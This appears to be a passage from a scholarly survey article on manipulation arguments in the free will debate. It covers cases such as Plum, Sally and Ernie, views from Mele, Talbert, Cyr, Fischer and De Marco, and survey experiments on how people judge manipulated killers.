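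Sofia Jeppsson defends the hard line by arguing that we should look at manipulated people from their own point of view. Her example is the Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, a hologram who acts as an engineer's program directs. Viewers tend to forget the program. They see him weigh his reasons and hold him responsible for what he decides. She thinks our doubts about Plum arise when we regard him from outside, as a link in a chain of causes.

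Moore objects that a person's inner experience can be wrong. If the neuroscientists stimulated Plum's brain so that he seemed to be walking on a beach, we would trust the outside view that he is sitting in a laboratory. But the comparison is imperfect because the beach is not there, whereas Plum really does want White dead and kills her for selfish reasons. He is mistaken only about where his selfishness came from, and structuralists think this has no bearing on his guilt.

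Moore also objects that compatibilists accept both descriptions of Plum, as a man weighing reasons and as the product of causes he did not control. If neither description outweighs the other, compatibilists are therefore worse off than libertarians, who deny that such causes determine what ordinary people do. He grants that libertarians have their own problems, such as explaining why an undetermined choice is not just luck.

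### Values that nobody chose

Some people's values change greatly without a neuroscientist's intervention. A religious convert may care about things that did not matter to him a month before. New parents often report that their priorities shifted in ways they did not foresee or control. If a new father neglects his friends, we do not normally excuse him on the ground that he never chose to care so much about his baby. McKenna says that cases like these are the closest a compatibilist can come to intuitive support for the claim that manipulated people can be responsible.

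Cases of religious conversion and new parenthood show that a person can be responsible for acting on values he did not choose. They are weaker evidence that someone like Sally is responsible. She was a kind woman until psychologists replaced her values overnight with those of a man who enjoys killing. A convert or new parent usually keeps many of his old commitments and can judge the new ones by them, but the psychologists erased whatever in Sally might have competed with the values they implanted.

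In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), Matthew Talbert defends the hard line without relying on such comparisons. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in treating blame as a response to the ill will, contempt or indifference that people show each other. On this account, we should ask whether a manipulated person's act expresses such an attitude.

Manipulation sometimes makes a person act without changing her values. Talbert borrows an example from Warren Quinn, who imagines being disposed to turn on every radio he sees, although he does not want to hear anything and sees nothing good about the radios being on. Talbert calls this an urge, as distinct from a desire, which involves seeing something in favour of the act. If a manipulator implanted an overwhelming urge to push a stranger, the urge would not make the victim think any less of strangers, so Talbert would excuse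 her. He also excuses the soldiers in *The Manchurian Candidate*, a thriller in which brainwashers control the soldiers' speech and movement without engaging their values. He would excuse them equally if a disease had affected them in the same way.

Implanted values shape what a person counts as a reason. In Mele's original story, Beth is an academic who values many things besides her work, and her dean hires brainwashers to give her the values of Ann, a colleague who works twelve hours a day. Talbert imagines that Beth, in her new zeal for success, deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. Beth has considered Ann's interests and decided that they matter less than her own career. Talbert thinks that telling Ann not to blame Beth would be asking her to treat a deliberate injury like a mauling by a wild animal. He also rejects the idea that the values belong to the dean, because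 they guide Beth's own judgments, which he thinks is enough to make them hers.

Talbert also asks us to suppose that ten years pass after the brainwashing. It would be strange if Beth had done nothing in that time that deserved praise or blame. Mele allows that a victim may be excused only for a while, but Talbert asks how the passing years would make her responsible. Children become responsible as they acquire adult capacities, but Beth already had those when the ten years began.

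Talbert makes a strong case that Ann's resentment is reasonable, but it is less clear that Beth deserves it simply because of what she did. Ann could be right that Beth holds her in contempt, and right to avoid her, while someone else who knew about the dean could still wonder whether Beth deserved to suffer for an outlook that somebody else had given her. On Talbert's account, engineered values excuse a person only if they do not work as values normally do.

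### Living in a simulation

A recent argument for the hard line begins with the idea that we might all be living in a computer simulation, which some philosophers take seriously as a description of our world. Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, argues as follows:

1. Anyone who lives in a simulation is manipulated.
2. People who live in a simulation can still be morally responsible for what they do.
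3. Our own world is a simulation.
4. So a person can be manipulated and still be morally responsible.

To defend the first premise, Wen compares a simulation with a case like Ernie's. A programmer sets the starting values of a simulation, say the speed of a car and the friction of the road, and the program's rules then produce a crash without further help. Diana likewise arranged a starting point, and the laws of nature determined what followed. In both cases one party fixes an earlier state, independent rules lead from it to a later state, and someone else brings about the later state while apparently acting for himself. Wen concludes that the two cases have no difference relevant to responsibility.

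Wen gives two kinds of reason for the second premise. One is that simulators ought to let the inhabitants of their simulations be responsible, because the inhabitants' lives would otherwise be less meaningful. The other is that a simulated world meets the external conditions that responsibility requires.

Few readers will accept the third premise, which Wen assumes for the sake of argument, but the other two challenge incompatibilists even without it. If physicists announced that our world was a simulation, most people would probably go on blaming burglars. If they would be right to do so, and if simulated people are manipulated people, then manipulation does not always excuse what someone does.

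An incompatibilist could accept that simulated people are manipulated and conclude that the announcement should make us stop blaming burglars. Someone who wanted to excuse Ernie but not the burglars could instead attack the first premise. Diana created Ernie so that he would perform a particular act, whereas a simulator may only be curious about what will happen. Wen mentions that simulators are often uncertain about their results but considers this irrelevant to responsibility. Kearns's stories in which Diana's plan for Ernie fails, however, suggest that many people would find it relevant. A simulator who wants nothing in particular from the burglar is more like a Diana whose plan fails than one whose plan succeeds.

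### Reversing a character overnight

Mele's reversal stories are the hardest cases for structuralists. In one, Art has spent years making himself so generous that he cannot bring himself to refuse a homeless child's reasonable request for help. Bart has spent years making himself selfish, and enjoys humiliating homeless people. One night someone replaces Bart's values with copies of Art's. The next day each man helps a homeless child and fully identifies with the desire that moves him. Mele points out that on Frankfurt's principle, if Art is morally responsible for helping, so is Bart. Yet Art became generous through years of his own effort, while Bart would probably have mocked the child a day earlier.

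Sally's story raises the same difficulty about blame. Her new values come from Chuck, who once had mixed feelings about torturing animals and deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about it. Both go on to kill, but many readers blame only Chuck.

Dana Nelkin's view that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons can explain part of this. On her view, Sally is not to blame if she lost that ability overnight, while Bart can deserve credit because he gained it. Her view does not explain the judgment that Bart deserves no more credit than Sally deserves blame.

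### Less to blame, or to blame for less

McKenna has a different explanation of why Sally and Chuck seem unequal. He suggests that a person manipulated in mid-life is just as responsible as anyone else for what she does afterwards, but for fewer things overall. Chuck is to blame both for killing his victim and for having become cruel, whereas Sally is to blame only for killing hers. On this view, readers are right to sense that Chuck has more to answer for, but wrong to conclude that Sally is blameless.

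Taylor Cyr thinks this still leaves Sally with too much blame for the killing itself. In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, he proposes that a person's past can reduce her responsibility for an act but cannot remove it. He argues that responsibility varies with control, and that luck reduces control. Someone whose character is a matter of luck therefore has less control over the acts that come from it. People gradually reduce this luck as they reflect on their values and choose how to live. Beth had done so for years before the dean intervened. The brainwashing put her back in something like the position of a child whose character is still mostly shaped by other people. So when she stays late to review a manuscript for a journal, she is slightly responsible for doing so, but much less than Ann would be.

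Cyr argues that, unless nobody is ever responsible, each of us as a child performed a first action for which we were responsible, and did so with a character that we were not responsible for having. If that did not excuse us, it cannot completely excuse Beth. Mele replies that an ordinary child already has some control over his values by then, although not enough to make him responsible for them. Cyr answers with two boys who have the same values and abilities. Tony developed his normally, while a manipulator has just given Anton his. Mele must say that Tony can be responsible for what he does and Anton cannot, although neither is responsible for his values. Cyr finds this implausible, but expects historicists to disagree.

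He therefore adds arguments that do not depend on the boys. If Beth starts out slightly responsible, her responsibility can increase as she examines and revises her new values, whereas a historicist has to explain how and when it returns. Cyr also discusses Mele's story about Carl, who has given up snacks and successfully resists most of his urges to eat one. A manipulator flashes a hidden message that gives Carl one more urge of ordinary strength, and he gives in. Mele thinks Carl is plausibly responsible for eating the snack. Cyr imagines a series of increasingly strong messages, ending with one that does to Carl what the dean did to Beth. It would be odd for Carl to be fully responsible up to some point in the series and not responsible at all just after it. On Cyr's view, Carl's responsibility declines as the influence grows. A historicist could say the same, as Cyr partly concedes, but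 would then have to give up the idea that only the extreme cases need special treatment.

Montminy and Tinney give a third reason to blame Plum less, one that does not depend on his past. They argue that doing the right thing is harder for the stimulated Plum than for an ordinary person, since he would spare White in relatively few of the slightly different situations he might have been in. This gives Plum a partial excuse that an ordinary man under great temptation might also have.

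Other structuralists deny that manipulation reduces responsibility at all. Manuel Vargas imagines that manipulators make Beth evil for a single day, and judges that she is responsible for the evil she does that day, even if she is her old self the next morning. David Brink describes Fig, whose psychosis prevents her from responding properly to reasons. Manipulators restore her to reason, and she then kills a man. Brink thinks she has no more excuse than any other sane killer. His case is useful because the manipulators improved Fig's capacities, which makes it harder to excuse her just because someone interfered with her. It has little bearing on Sally, whose capacities were never in doubt and whose values the psychologists replaced.

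Cyr's proposal also depends on measuring blame by control. McKenna has suggested to him that blame might depend instead on how much ill will a person shows, in which case Sally and Chuck could be equally to blame. The proposal would not distinguish Ernie from Bernie either, since they are equally lucky in their characters.

### From the arm to the brain

Moore tries to show that the hard line is untenable even for a convinced structuralist. In his first case, nobody would blame Plum. A scientist attaches a device to Plum's arm and presses a button, which makes his muscles contract so that his arm rises and his finger pulls the trigger. Plum did not want to kill White and is bewildered to see her fall. In the next case, the scientist stimulates the nerve cells in the brain that control the arm, and Plum is as innocent as before. The scientist then moves her device back along the chain of causes,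 one nerve cell at a time, until she is stimulating the regions where Plum deliberates. Moore argues that if Plum was innocent when she stimulated one cell, he can hardly become guilty when she stimulates the cell before it.

Moore repeats the progression in psychological terms. At first the scientist gives Plum only a sudden intention, which arises from no desire or deliberation. Then she gives him a desire to kill White and selfish reasons for it, but suppresses his moral reasoning. Next she leaves his moral reasoning intact and makes the selfish reasons slightly stronger. Finally she stimulates him so that he also wants to be the kind of person who wants to kill White. Plum now meets Frankfurt's condition, so a follower of Frankfurt has to say that this last stimulation turned an innocent man into a murderer. Moore finds that incredible, since the scientist has merely interfered with Plum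 once more.

The argument has force against anyone who thinks that a single extra attitude makes all the difference, but less against the hard line in general. Everyone except a complete sceptic accepts that children become responsible, even though they do so through changes so small that no single one seems decisive. A structuralist can likewise say that Plum becomes more responsible as more of his own reasoning goes into the killing.

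The case Moore uses to link the arm to Pereboom's Case 1 also has a problem. As he describes it, the stimulation makes Plum reason selfishly and, at the same time, makes his motor neurons fire. If the firing does not depend on the reasoning, Plum's selfishness plays no part in White's death, and a hard-liner can excuse him. But in Case 1, Plum kills White because of how he reasons.

Maria Sekatskaya's series of cases leads to the opposite conclusion. In the first, a colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and he kills her. Plum seems responsible, and equally so if the colleague is really a neuroscientist in disguise. In later cases, the neuroscientist first makes Plum hallucinate the conversation, then implants a false memory of it instead, and finally produces the desire directly. Sekatskaya thinks Plum is responsible in every case. Her series has a weakness too,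 since a man who acts on a hallucinated conversation has been badly misinformed, which can itself be an excuse.

Moore regards the two series as a stalemate at worst, and tries to break it with a test. His test is that a person is not responsible for an act completely caused by forces beyond their control. He applies this to Sekatskaya's first case and finds that Plum is innocent there too, if the conversation completely determined what he did. Anyone who accepts this principle can reject compatibilism without the stories about scientists. But compatibilists deny the principle, so the test will not break the stalemate for them.

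### How people judge manipulated killers

Much depends on how people react to cases like Plum's, so psychologists have measured their reactions. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven online experiments, each with 480 US participants. Every participant read one version of one of six stories. In a typical story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper wants to kill a man named Cedric, who is eating breakfast below. The tourist drops a drugged pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up, knocks over the table and kills Cedric. In the comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman decides that he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

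Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to say whether the businessman was morally responsible, deserved blame, exercised free will and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four answers into one score, then changed one feature of the tourist at a time to find out what lowered it. It made no significant difference whether the tourist was a human or an animal, dropped the nut on purpose, or merely foresaw that the businessman would jump up.

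Other features did lower the score. The table gives the businessman's average score across the six stories in the four experiments that included versions in which he meant to kill. The table's wording follows the skyscraper story.

| What the tourist did | Score | What the tourist did in the comparison version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned the death and used the drugged pill | 3.52 | Nothing: a pigeon dropped a nut by accident | 5.74 |
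| Meant the businessman to jump up | 5.47 | Only foresaw that he would | 5.83 |
| Also meant Cedric to die | 4.87 | Meant only to fluster the businessman | 5.44 |
| Planned the death and used the drugged pill | 3.63 | Planned the death and used a nut | 5.42 |

Only the pill brought the average below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that people mainly respond to bypassing, in which a manipulator gives someone an attitude in a way that avoids his normal reasoning. They infer that the two premises of the manipulation argument do not both fit ordinary judgments. People excuse the victim when the manipulator bypasses his reasoning, but determinism alone does not bypass anyone's reasoning.

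They also tested for the reverse effect, and in several experiments participants rated the tourist less responsible if the businessman meant to kill Cedric. The businessman cannot have influenced a tourist who had already dropped the pill, so some of the reduction seems to come from dividing responsibility between two people who want the same result. This gives some support to philosophers who suspect that we excuse Plum partly because we are focused on blaming the neuroscientists. The tourist affected the businessman's rating significantly more than the businessman affected the tourist's in only the two experiments with the pill.

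The pill is an imperfect test of the hard line, however. The story leaves out whether the businessman approves of his desire or could have resisted it, so participants may have pictured what Talbert calls an urge. Structuralists would excuse him for that too. In the version with the nut, the man would already rather kill than be scalded, so the bad values are his own.

Three further experiments used Mele's case of Sally, whose new values do fit together and whom structuralists would therefore blame. Some participants read about a Sally whom psychologists had made cruel overnight, and others about a Sally who had made herself cruel. In one comparison, about 96 per cent of those who read about the self-made Sally agreed that she was morally responsible for the killing, compared with about a third of those who read about the manipulated Sally (58 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent were neutral).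 Answers about whether she deserved punishment were similar. Participants held the manipulated Sally less responsible because they believed she had less free will, not because they believed she had become a different person. But the manipulated Sally, unlike the self-made one, had worked to become kind, and some participants may have been giving her credit for that.

Earlier work also found that the source of the influence matters. Murray and Lombrozo report a study by Adam Feltz in which participants gave significantly different ratings of freedom and blame for each of Pereboom's four cases. Participants thought a brain tumour reduced the killer's responsibility less than an intentional manipulator did. This is awkward for Pereboom, who argues that replacing the neuroscientists with a mindless machine should change nothing.

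Tierney and Andrew Latham suspect that another feature matters, and have run experiments to test their account. The neuroscientists manipulate only Plum, whereas determinism would apply to everyone equally, so perhaps we excuse him because he has been singled out. Moore objects that if billions of manipulators each controlled one person, nobody would seem responsible. Wen's simulated world is close to this, but Wen judges that its inhabitants would be responsible, so philosophers disagree about such worlds.

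### What intuitions can settle

The experiments partly support Pereboom and Mele. Most people become reluctant to blame a person whose values someone else has abruptly replaced, and a structuralist has to explain why. But a third of those who read about the manipulated Sally still blamed her, so an argument that depends on her innocence being obvious will fail to persuade many people.

Judgments of this kind may also be about something other than deserved blame. Fischer has suggested that when we excuse manipulated people, we are noticing that they lack autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. One of Moore's examples illustrates the distinction, although he uses it against the hard line. An actress is unsure whether to sleep with a casting agent in return for a role. He secretly drugs her drink to strengthen her wish for the part, and she agrees. Moore is surely right that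 she has not freely consented, but consent may require more than responsibility does. If the same drug had led her to sabotage a rival's audition, we might think she owed the rival an apology.

Surveys can test suggestions like Fischer's by changing one feature of a story at a time, as Murray and Lombrozo did. They cannot show that the majority is right about Sally, since people might be excusing her out of sympathy or blaming ordinary murderers out of habit. The results also don't extend easily to Ernie, because both the pill and the overnight change interfere with an adult who already has values. Feltz's version of Case 2, which used genetic programming, comes closest to testing original design, and his participants judged it differently from direct control of the brain.

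Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that a person under direct manipulation does not act intentionally. If so, readers who excuse the stimulated Plum in Case 1 may be right, but for a reason that does not apply in Case 4.

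## Whether the difference lies in bypassing a person's capacities

Anyone who excuses Sally but blames ordinary murderers has to explain the difference. One common answer is that it lies in how she acquired her new values. People can assess their values, endorse them, and keep or revise them after reflection. The psychologists who changed Sally overnight engaged none of these capacities, and in that sense bypassed them. Mele, Fischer, Ravizza and Ishtiyaque Haji have all used bypassing to explain why some manipulated people are not responsible, and so has McKenna, despite his hard line on Plum.

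Bypassing theorists reject the no-difference premise, at least for someone like Sally. Even if determinism is true, people have these capacities and often use them when they come to value something. A woman who becomes a vegetarian after months of arguing with her sister has used them, even if the past and the laws of nature determined the outcome.

### Chuck and Sweet Sally

De Marco and Cyr (2024) quote Mele's stories about Chuck and Sally side by side in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. The stories separate a person's history from her state of mind when she acts. Chuck freely set out to get rid of his reservations about cruelty, while Sally was kind until psychologists gave her his values.

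The psychologists erased the values in Sally that would have competed with Chuck's, but they left her memory intact, which is partly why her desire to kill her neighbour George surprises her. She sees no good reason to hold back if she can get away with it.

Sally does use her capacities that day, reflecting, endorsing and planning as competently as Chuck. But she judges the new desire by values that the psychologists installed along with it, so her approval is a product of the same intervention and not an independent check on the desire. Chuck's approval of his own cruelty is no more admirable, but it came from choices he made when he still had some reservations.

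### Mele's four clauses

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates a condition from his 2019 book that covers people like Sally. By a person's values he means things that she is drawn towards and believes to be good. According to Mele, a person does not act freely and is not morally responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even acquiring a desire to do that kind of thing.
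2. The person was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which the person did not consent and for which the person is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed those values and made the act attractive.
4. Because of this transformation, one of two things holds. Either the person can still do otherwise, but only because of values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike the erased ones, or the new values leave the person unable to do otherwise, in roughly the sense in which Martin Luther said that he could do no other.

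The last sense of "unable" comes from Daniel Dennett's reading of Luther. Luther could not do otherwise because he saw the situation so clearly, not because anything was wrong with his reasoning.

Sally meets the first clause because her old character ruled out any desire to kill. She meets the second if, as in Mele's preferred version, she had worked hard to become kind. She meets the third because the psychologists changed her in a single night without asking her, so that killing George, once unthinkable, became attractive to her.

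The fourth clause concerns whether anything left of the old Sally could have held her back. She would have spared George if she had thought the police would catch her. If that caution comes from Chuck's values, it is not left over from the kind woman she was before. If she found the killing so obviously worthwhile that she could not have done otherwise, she meets the other half of the clause. Either way, Mele excuses her.

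The fourth clause is strict. Suppose the psychologists had overlooked Sally's old affection for George's small daughter, and this affection gave her some ability to leave him alone. The clause would then be false of her, because one of her own values would have contributed to that ability.

### What follows when a clause is false

Even if Sally had kept her affection for the daughter, she would not automatically be to blame. Mele claims that the four clauses together are enough to excuse someone, from which he infers that a responsible person must fail at least one. He does not claim that nothing else excuses, so a manipulated person who fails one clause, or all four, might still be excused for some other reason.

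Mele gives an example in which the clauses are false but he still withholds credit. Mickey is a very nice little boy, and his kindness to a playmate is arguably the first act for which he is responsible. Mike is a little rascal who would have been unkind in the same situation. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with a copy of Mickey's. They also give him a view of himself as someone others can fairly praise and resent, and the next day he is kind to his playmate too. Mike does not meet Mele's condition, since a small child has no long-standing system of values for which he is responsible. But Mele is strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for the kindness, because the manipulators implanted the values behind it without his consent, those values are very different from his old ones, and he would have had no chance of doing it without the manipulators.

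McKenna disagrees about small children. He thinks a child's first values are a matter of pure luck, so how the child got them cannot matter when he first becomes slightly responsible. Their content can matter, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency. Mele answers by reversing the story. If manipulators gave Mickey the rascal's values overnight and he gleefully did something unkind the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour, which gave him some control over his old values, though not enough to make him responsible for them. This is the more persuasive of Mele's two stories about the boys, but that may be partly because we are reluctant to blame small children for anything.

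Mele also seems willing to drop the clause about being responsible for the old values. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, reports Mele's suggestion that the other three clauses would still be enough to excuse someone. That seems right, because if Sally owed her kindness entirely to loving parents and had never worked at it, the psychologists would have done much the same thing to her.

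### Owning the process behind an act

Mele describes a past that excuses people, while Fischer and Ravizza state a condition that every directly responsible person must meet. The process that leads to an act, which they call its mechanism, must be the person's own. People make a kind of mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which is a matter of what they believe about themselves. A person must see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world, and as a fair target for resentment, gratitude and similar responses, which philosophers call reactive attitudes. She must also base these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. A child could get such evidence when people thank her for sharing a toy or tell her off for breaking one.

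Ownership covers a whole kind of mechanism, so a person does not have to take responsibility again before each act. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) explains that, on Fischer's view, bypassing undermines ownership only when the change is substantial enough that the person acts from a kind of mechanism for which she has not previously taken responsibility. Fischer adds that people need a reasonable and fair opportunity to filter a new attitude through their own character and reasoning. Sally had no such opportunity, because the psychologists had replaced the relevant parts of her character before she woke.

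Mele tests the requirement about evidence with a man named Phil. For philosophical reasons, Phil has believed for years that nobody is a fair target for the reactive attitudes. He is also a kind man who gives money to good causes and helps his neighbours. One night, surgeons implant the belief that his philosophical reasoning was faulty and that he is a fair target. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit.

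Phil now has the beliefs that Fischer and Ravizza require, but he did not get them from his experience as an agent. Mele expects that few readers will want to deny Phil credit for his work on the house. The example is well chosen, because the surgery changed only Phil's view of himself, and his generosity was already his own. For the same reason, it does little to show that ownership is unimportant when a manipulator replaces a person's values.

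Pereboom makes the opposite objection to ownership, that a manipulated person can have it and still be innocent. Fischer thinks that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, where neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason, but can be responsible in Case 2, where they programmed him at the start of his life. Pereboom replies in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Plum owns his reasoning as much in Case 1 as in Case 2. Disappointing news can make people behave badly, and a disgusting smell can make them judge others more harshly, but we do not conclude that their reasoning has stopped being their own.

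Pereboom therefore makes the neuroscientists' push only as strong as it has to be. They calculate that an extra 15 units of selfishness will guarantee that Plum decides to kill White, and because more would be expensive, they induce exactly 15. If Plum had heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units to guarantee that decision, so with 15 he would have spared her. The push is therefore not irresistible, and Plum still responds to reasons. Pereboom also limits the equipment to 15 units, so that readers will not imagine the neuroscientists adding more if Plum resists. He thinks Plum is still not responsible.

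Bypassing theorists can answer that a smaller push excuses a person less. McKenna, whom De Marco quotes, compares such a push to bad digestion, a spike in blood sugar or an unexpected remark about one's abusive father. He suspects that neutral people would stop excusing Plum once they saw how little the neuroscientists had to do.

Pereboom insists that the neuroscientists knew 15 units would guarantee the killing. But in a deterministic world, a bad smell could also guarantee it. A reader who excuses Plum but would blame him if a smell had made him equally selfish seems to be responding to what the neuroscientists knew and intended, which does not affect whether Plum's reasoning was his own.

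### Agents without a past

Mele and Fischer disagree partly about what kind of history a person must have to be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement is positive, because people must have come to see themselves in a certain way through the right kind of experience. Mele's is negative, because people only have to lack a certain kind of past. Similarly, a club might require its drivers to have passed an advanced test, or only not to have lost their licence for drunk driving. A new driver would meet only the second requirement.

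Mele adopts only a negative requirement because of instant agents, imaginary people who have no past. His example is Athena, who magically comes into existence with many beliefs, desires and values, and who can drop any of those values at will. If she is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does. A positive requirement rules this out, since it implies that nobody can be responsible for a first action.

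Athena may not be possible. On Donald Davidson's view of the mind, a being with her origins would have no thoughts at first, because having thoughts requires the right kind of causal history. Mele therefore describes another kind of being, called a minuteling. Technicians grow a cloned human body and keep it unconscious for years while they exercise its muscles. They copy the complete psychological profile of a real person, including apparent memories, and merge the copy with the body. The minuteling wakes for the first time with an adult's mind and can live for no more than a minute.

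Because the profile comes from a real person, even Davidson could accept that the minuteling has beliefs and desires. Mele puts the minuteling and a normal, responsible adult with the same psychology in exactly similar situations, where each must make an important moral decision immediately. Mele is undecided about whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision.

Defenders of a positive requirement might deny that the minuteling is a new person. If it is the person whose profile the technicians copied, now in two places at once, it already has a long past. Mele thinks they are two different people, but he points out that this defence would rest on a theory of personal identity and tell us little about responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza could instead accept that the minuteling is a new person and explain why its view of itself does not count. This is difficult, because the minuteling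 already sees itself as a fair target for praise and blame, and a structuralist will ask why it matters where that belief came from. Fischer has said he is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that instant agents are possible.

If Mele added the simplest positive requirement, that a responsible person must have acted at least once before, he would exclude Athena and the minuteling but no actual adult, since children act for years before they are responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement is more demanding, and the difference could matter for someone like Phil.

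### Carl's snacks and the size of the change

De Marco points out that current bypassing theorists reject a simpler rule than Mele's, on which an act is never free if it comes from an attitude that the person acquired through bypassing and did not arrange or consent to. They reject it because it would excuse too much. Many everyday influences, including digestion and blood sugar, may bypass our judgment, and if each of them excused us, we would be responsible for very little.

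The case of Carl, who has committed to giving up snacks for six months, shows why a rule like that goes too far. In one version of the story, the manipulator's hidden messages give him about one extra urge to snack each day. He can always resist, but he gives in about 5 per cent of the time, which comes to around nine snacks over the six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating them depends on whether the urges came from the messages or arose in the normal way.

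Carl clearly does not satisfy Mele's four clauses. His values never ruled out wanting a snack, the messages did not transform them, and his own commitment helps him resist. Failing to satisfy the clauses is never enough to make someone responsible, so the case for blaming Carl rests on the fact that he faced an ordinary temptation with his values and self-control intact.

So bypassing has to come with something else before it excuses anyone, and bypassing theorists agree that the size of the change matters. According to De Marco, it could be measured by how many attitudes changed, how much each changed, how central they are to the person, or how easily the person can resist or alter the new ones. McKenna holds that an implanted attitude undermines freedom only if the person can neither get rid of it nor weaken it before acting, and had no opportunity to assess it using her own abilities.

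These features all come in degrees, so there are many possible cases between Carl and Sally. De Marco suggests that larger changes excuse a person more, so people in the middle would be partly responsible. This lets historicists avoid the sudden jump that Cyr found odd in his series of increasingly strong messages to Carl. But it makes the view less definite, because nobody has worked out how to weigh a small change in a central value against a large change in a minor one.

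A long series of small changes is a harder case still. De Marco imagines a manipulator who influences Plum slightly, again and again throughout his life, until Plum decides to kill White. Plum can resist each influence. De Marco is unsure what people will think of this Plum. He warns that describing the story as a series of nudges can hide that it is also a series of choices Plum had control over. He adds that marketing and product design probably already influence most of us in this way. A compatibilist who blames this Plum can cite his opportunities to resist. If the influences came too quickly for him to examine or resist them, a bypassing theorist could excuse him. Mele's condition doesn't settle the matter because it covers only sudden changes.

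De Marco's paper on neurocorrectives, which are brain interventions meant to improve offenders' behaviour, applies these ideas to a real policy. Some jurisdictions already allow drugs that reduce the sex drive of sexual offenders. If a court imposes such a drug on a man, it changes him by bypassing his judgment. De Marco compares him with an offender who gives valid consent to the treatment, and with one whom a new teaching method reforms by engaging his reasoning. All three may end up equally unlikely to offend again, but on a bypassing view only the first may be less free in some of his later acts, because only he had no part in the change. De Marco also argues that the more thoroughly a compulsory treatment reforms an offender, the more likely it is to undermine his freedom in acts that come from his new attitudes.

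### Becoming responsible again

Every bypassing theorist has to answer Talbert's question of how the passing years could make Beth responsible. An obvious answer is that she needs a chance to think about her new values, but manipulated people often get that chance straight away.

De Marco illustrates the difficulty using Mele's story about Paul, a mediocre and selfish father. While he sleeps, scientists replace many of his values with those of Pat, who spent years turning himself into a wonderful father. Paul wakes up wanting to take out a large loan for his daughter's first year at an expensive college. He carefully reflects on his new values, embraces them and takes out the loan the same day. If reflection were enough, Paul would be responsible at once, and bypassing theorists could not explain why he seems to deserve less credit than Pat. But his reflection relied entirely on implanted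 values, as Sally's did. De Marco says no bypassing theorist has a fully developed answer to cases like this.

Mele has described one way such a person might recover. In De Marco's adaptation of his story, Paul has always valued his own happiness above everything else, and the scientists did not change this. Over the following year, Paul learns that nothing makes him happier than his children's welfare. He comes to accept his new values because they serve something he cared about all along, and from then on he can be responsible for acting on them.

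This works because one of Paul's old values survived and could guide his assessment of the new ones. Mele's story is less helpful for someone like Sally, whose competing values the psychologists erased. She might still have an old value that never competed with Chuck's, such as a love of gardening, but it is hard to see how that would let her judge whether to be cruel.

People recover more easily from narrow manipulation. De Marco adapts a story of Fischer and Ravizza's in which manipulators give Judith only a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane in the face. Judith can judge this desire by all the values she had before. If she thinks it over and decides that she does not want to change it, she can be responsible for acting on it. If she wants to be rid of it, De Marco suggests that she does not act freely on it if she has had no opportunity to change it or learn to resist it reliably.

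### Natalie and Ernie

Bypassing theorists can excuse a person whom nobody manipulated. The electromagnetic storm that changed Natalie engaged her judgment no more than the psychologists engaged Sally's, so a bypassing theorist can excuse both women for the same reason. Mele's third clause mentions manipulation, but De Marco replaces the word with "bypassing" because Mele has made clear elsewhere that the condition also applies when there is no manipulator. Many people excuse Natalie, which counts in favour of bypassing views. Xiaofei Liu, however, uses a case in which a machine sends out random signals to deny that such cases give bypassing views any advantage.

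Theorists who appeal to bypassing still cannot excuse Ernie, because the goddess Diana finished designing him before he had any capacities to bypass. He also does not meet Mele's conditions for being excused, and on Fischer and Ravizza's view he could come to own his reasoning as any other child does.

Bypassing theorists can respond by treating Ernie and Sally differently. De Marco and Cyr note that Fischer thinks Ernie is responsible and Sally is not, while Mele argues only that this may be so. Mele's view doesn't commit him either way about Ernie, because his condition identifies some people who are not responsible and leaves open whether others are. A theorist who follows Fischer takes the soft line on Sally and the hard line on Ernie. The theorist can explain the difference by pointing out that Ernie has the same history of learning, choosing and reconsidering as Bernie, whereas Sally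 has no such history behind the values that led her to kill.

But an incompatibilist can leave out Sally's case and argue from Ernie's alone. Bypassing theorists can respond to that argument only by accepting that Ernie is blameworthy. Anyone who is sure that Ernie is innocent and Bernie is guilty has to explain the difference by what Diana did, since the two men have the same capacities and use them in the same way.

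## Whether the difference lies in another agent's control

Ernie and Bernie steal from the hospice for the same reasons and after the same deliberation, but only Ernie's theft was part of someone else's plan. Many compatibilists think this difference answers the manipulation argument. On a manipulator-focused view, Ernie is less responsible because he was subject to another agent's will, so he deserves less blame than Bernie and perhaps none. If so, the no-difference premise is false, and a compatibilist can excuse Ernie without excusing everyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom counts this among the prominent soft-line replies to his argument.

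De Marco and Cyr observe that most new attempts to explain why manipulated people are not responsible appeal to another agent's control. They suspect this is because bypassing theorists cannot excuse Ernie. But manipulator-focused theorists have no ground for excusing Natalie, whose values were replaced by a storm, because nobody controls her. Many of them are happy to accept that.

Some versions of this view rely on little more than an image. Lycan spoke of puppets, and Jenann Ismael describes the manipulated person as "merely a puppet, an extension, or an automaton". But parents, teachers and friends also try to get people to do things, and nobody thinks they all control those people. A full account has to explain which kinds of influence amount to control, and why control should excuse someone when undirected causes with the same effects would not.

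### Fewer available lives

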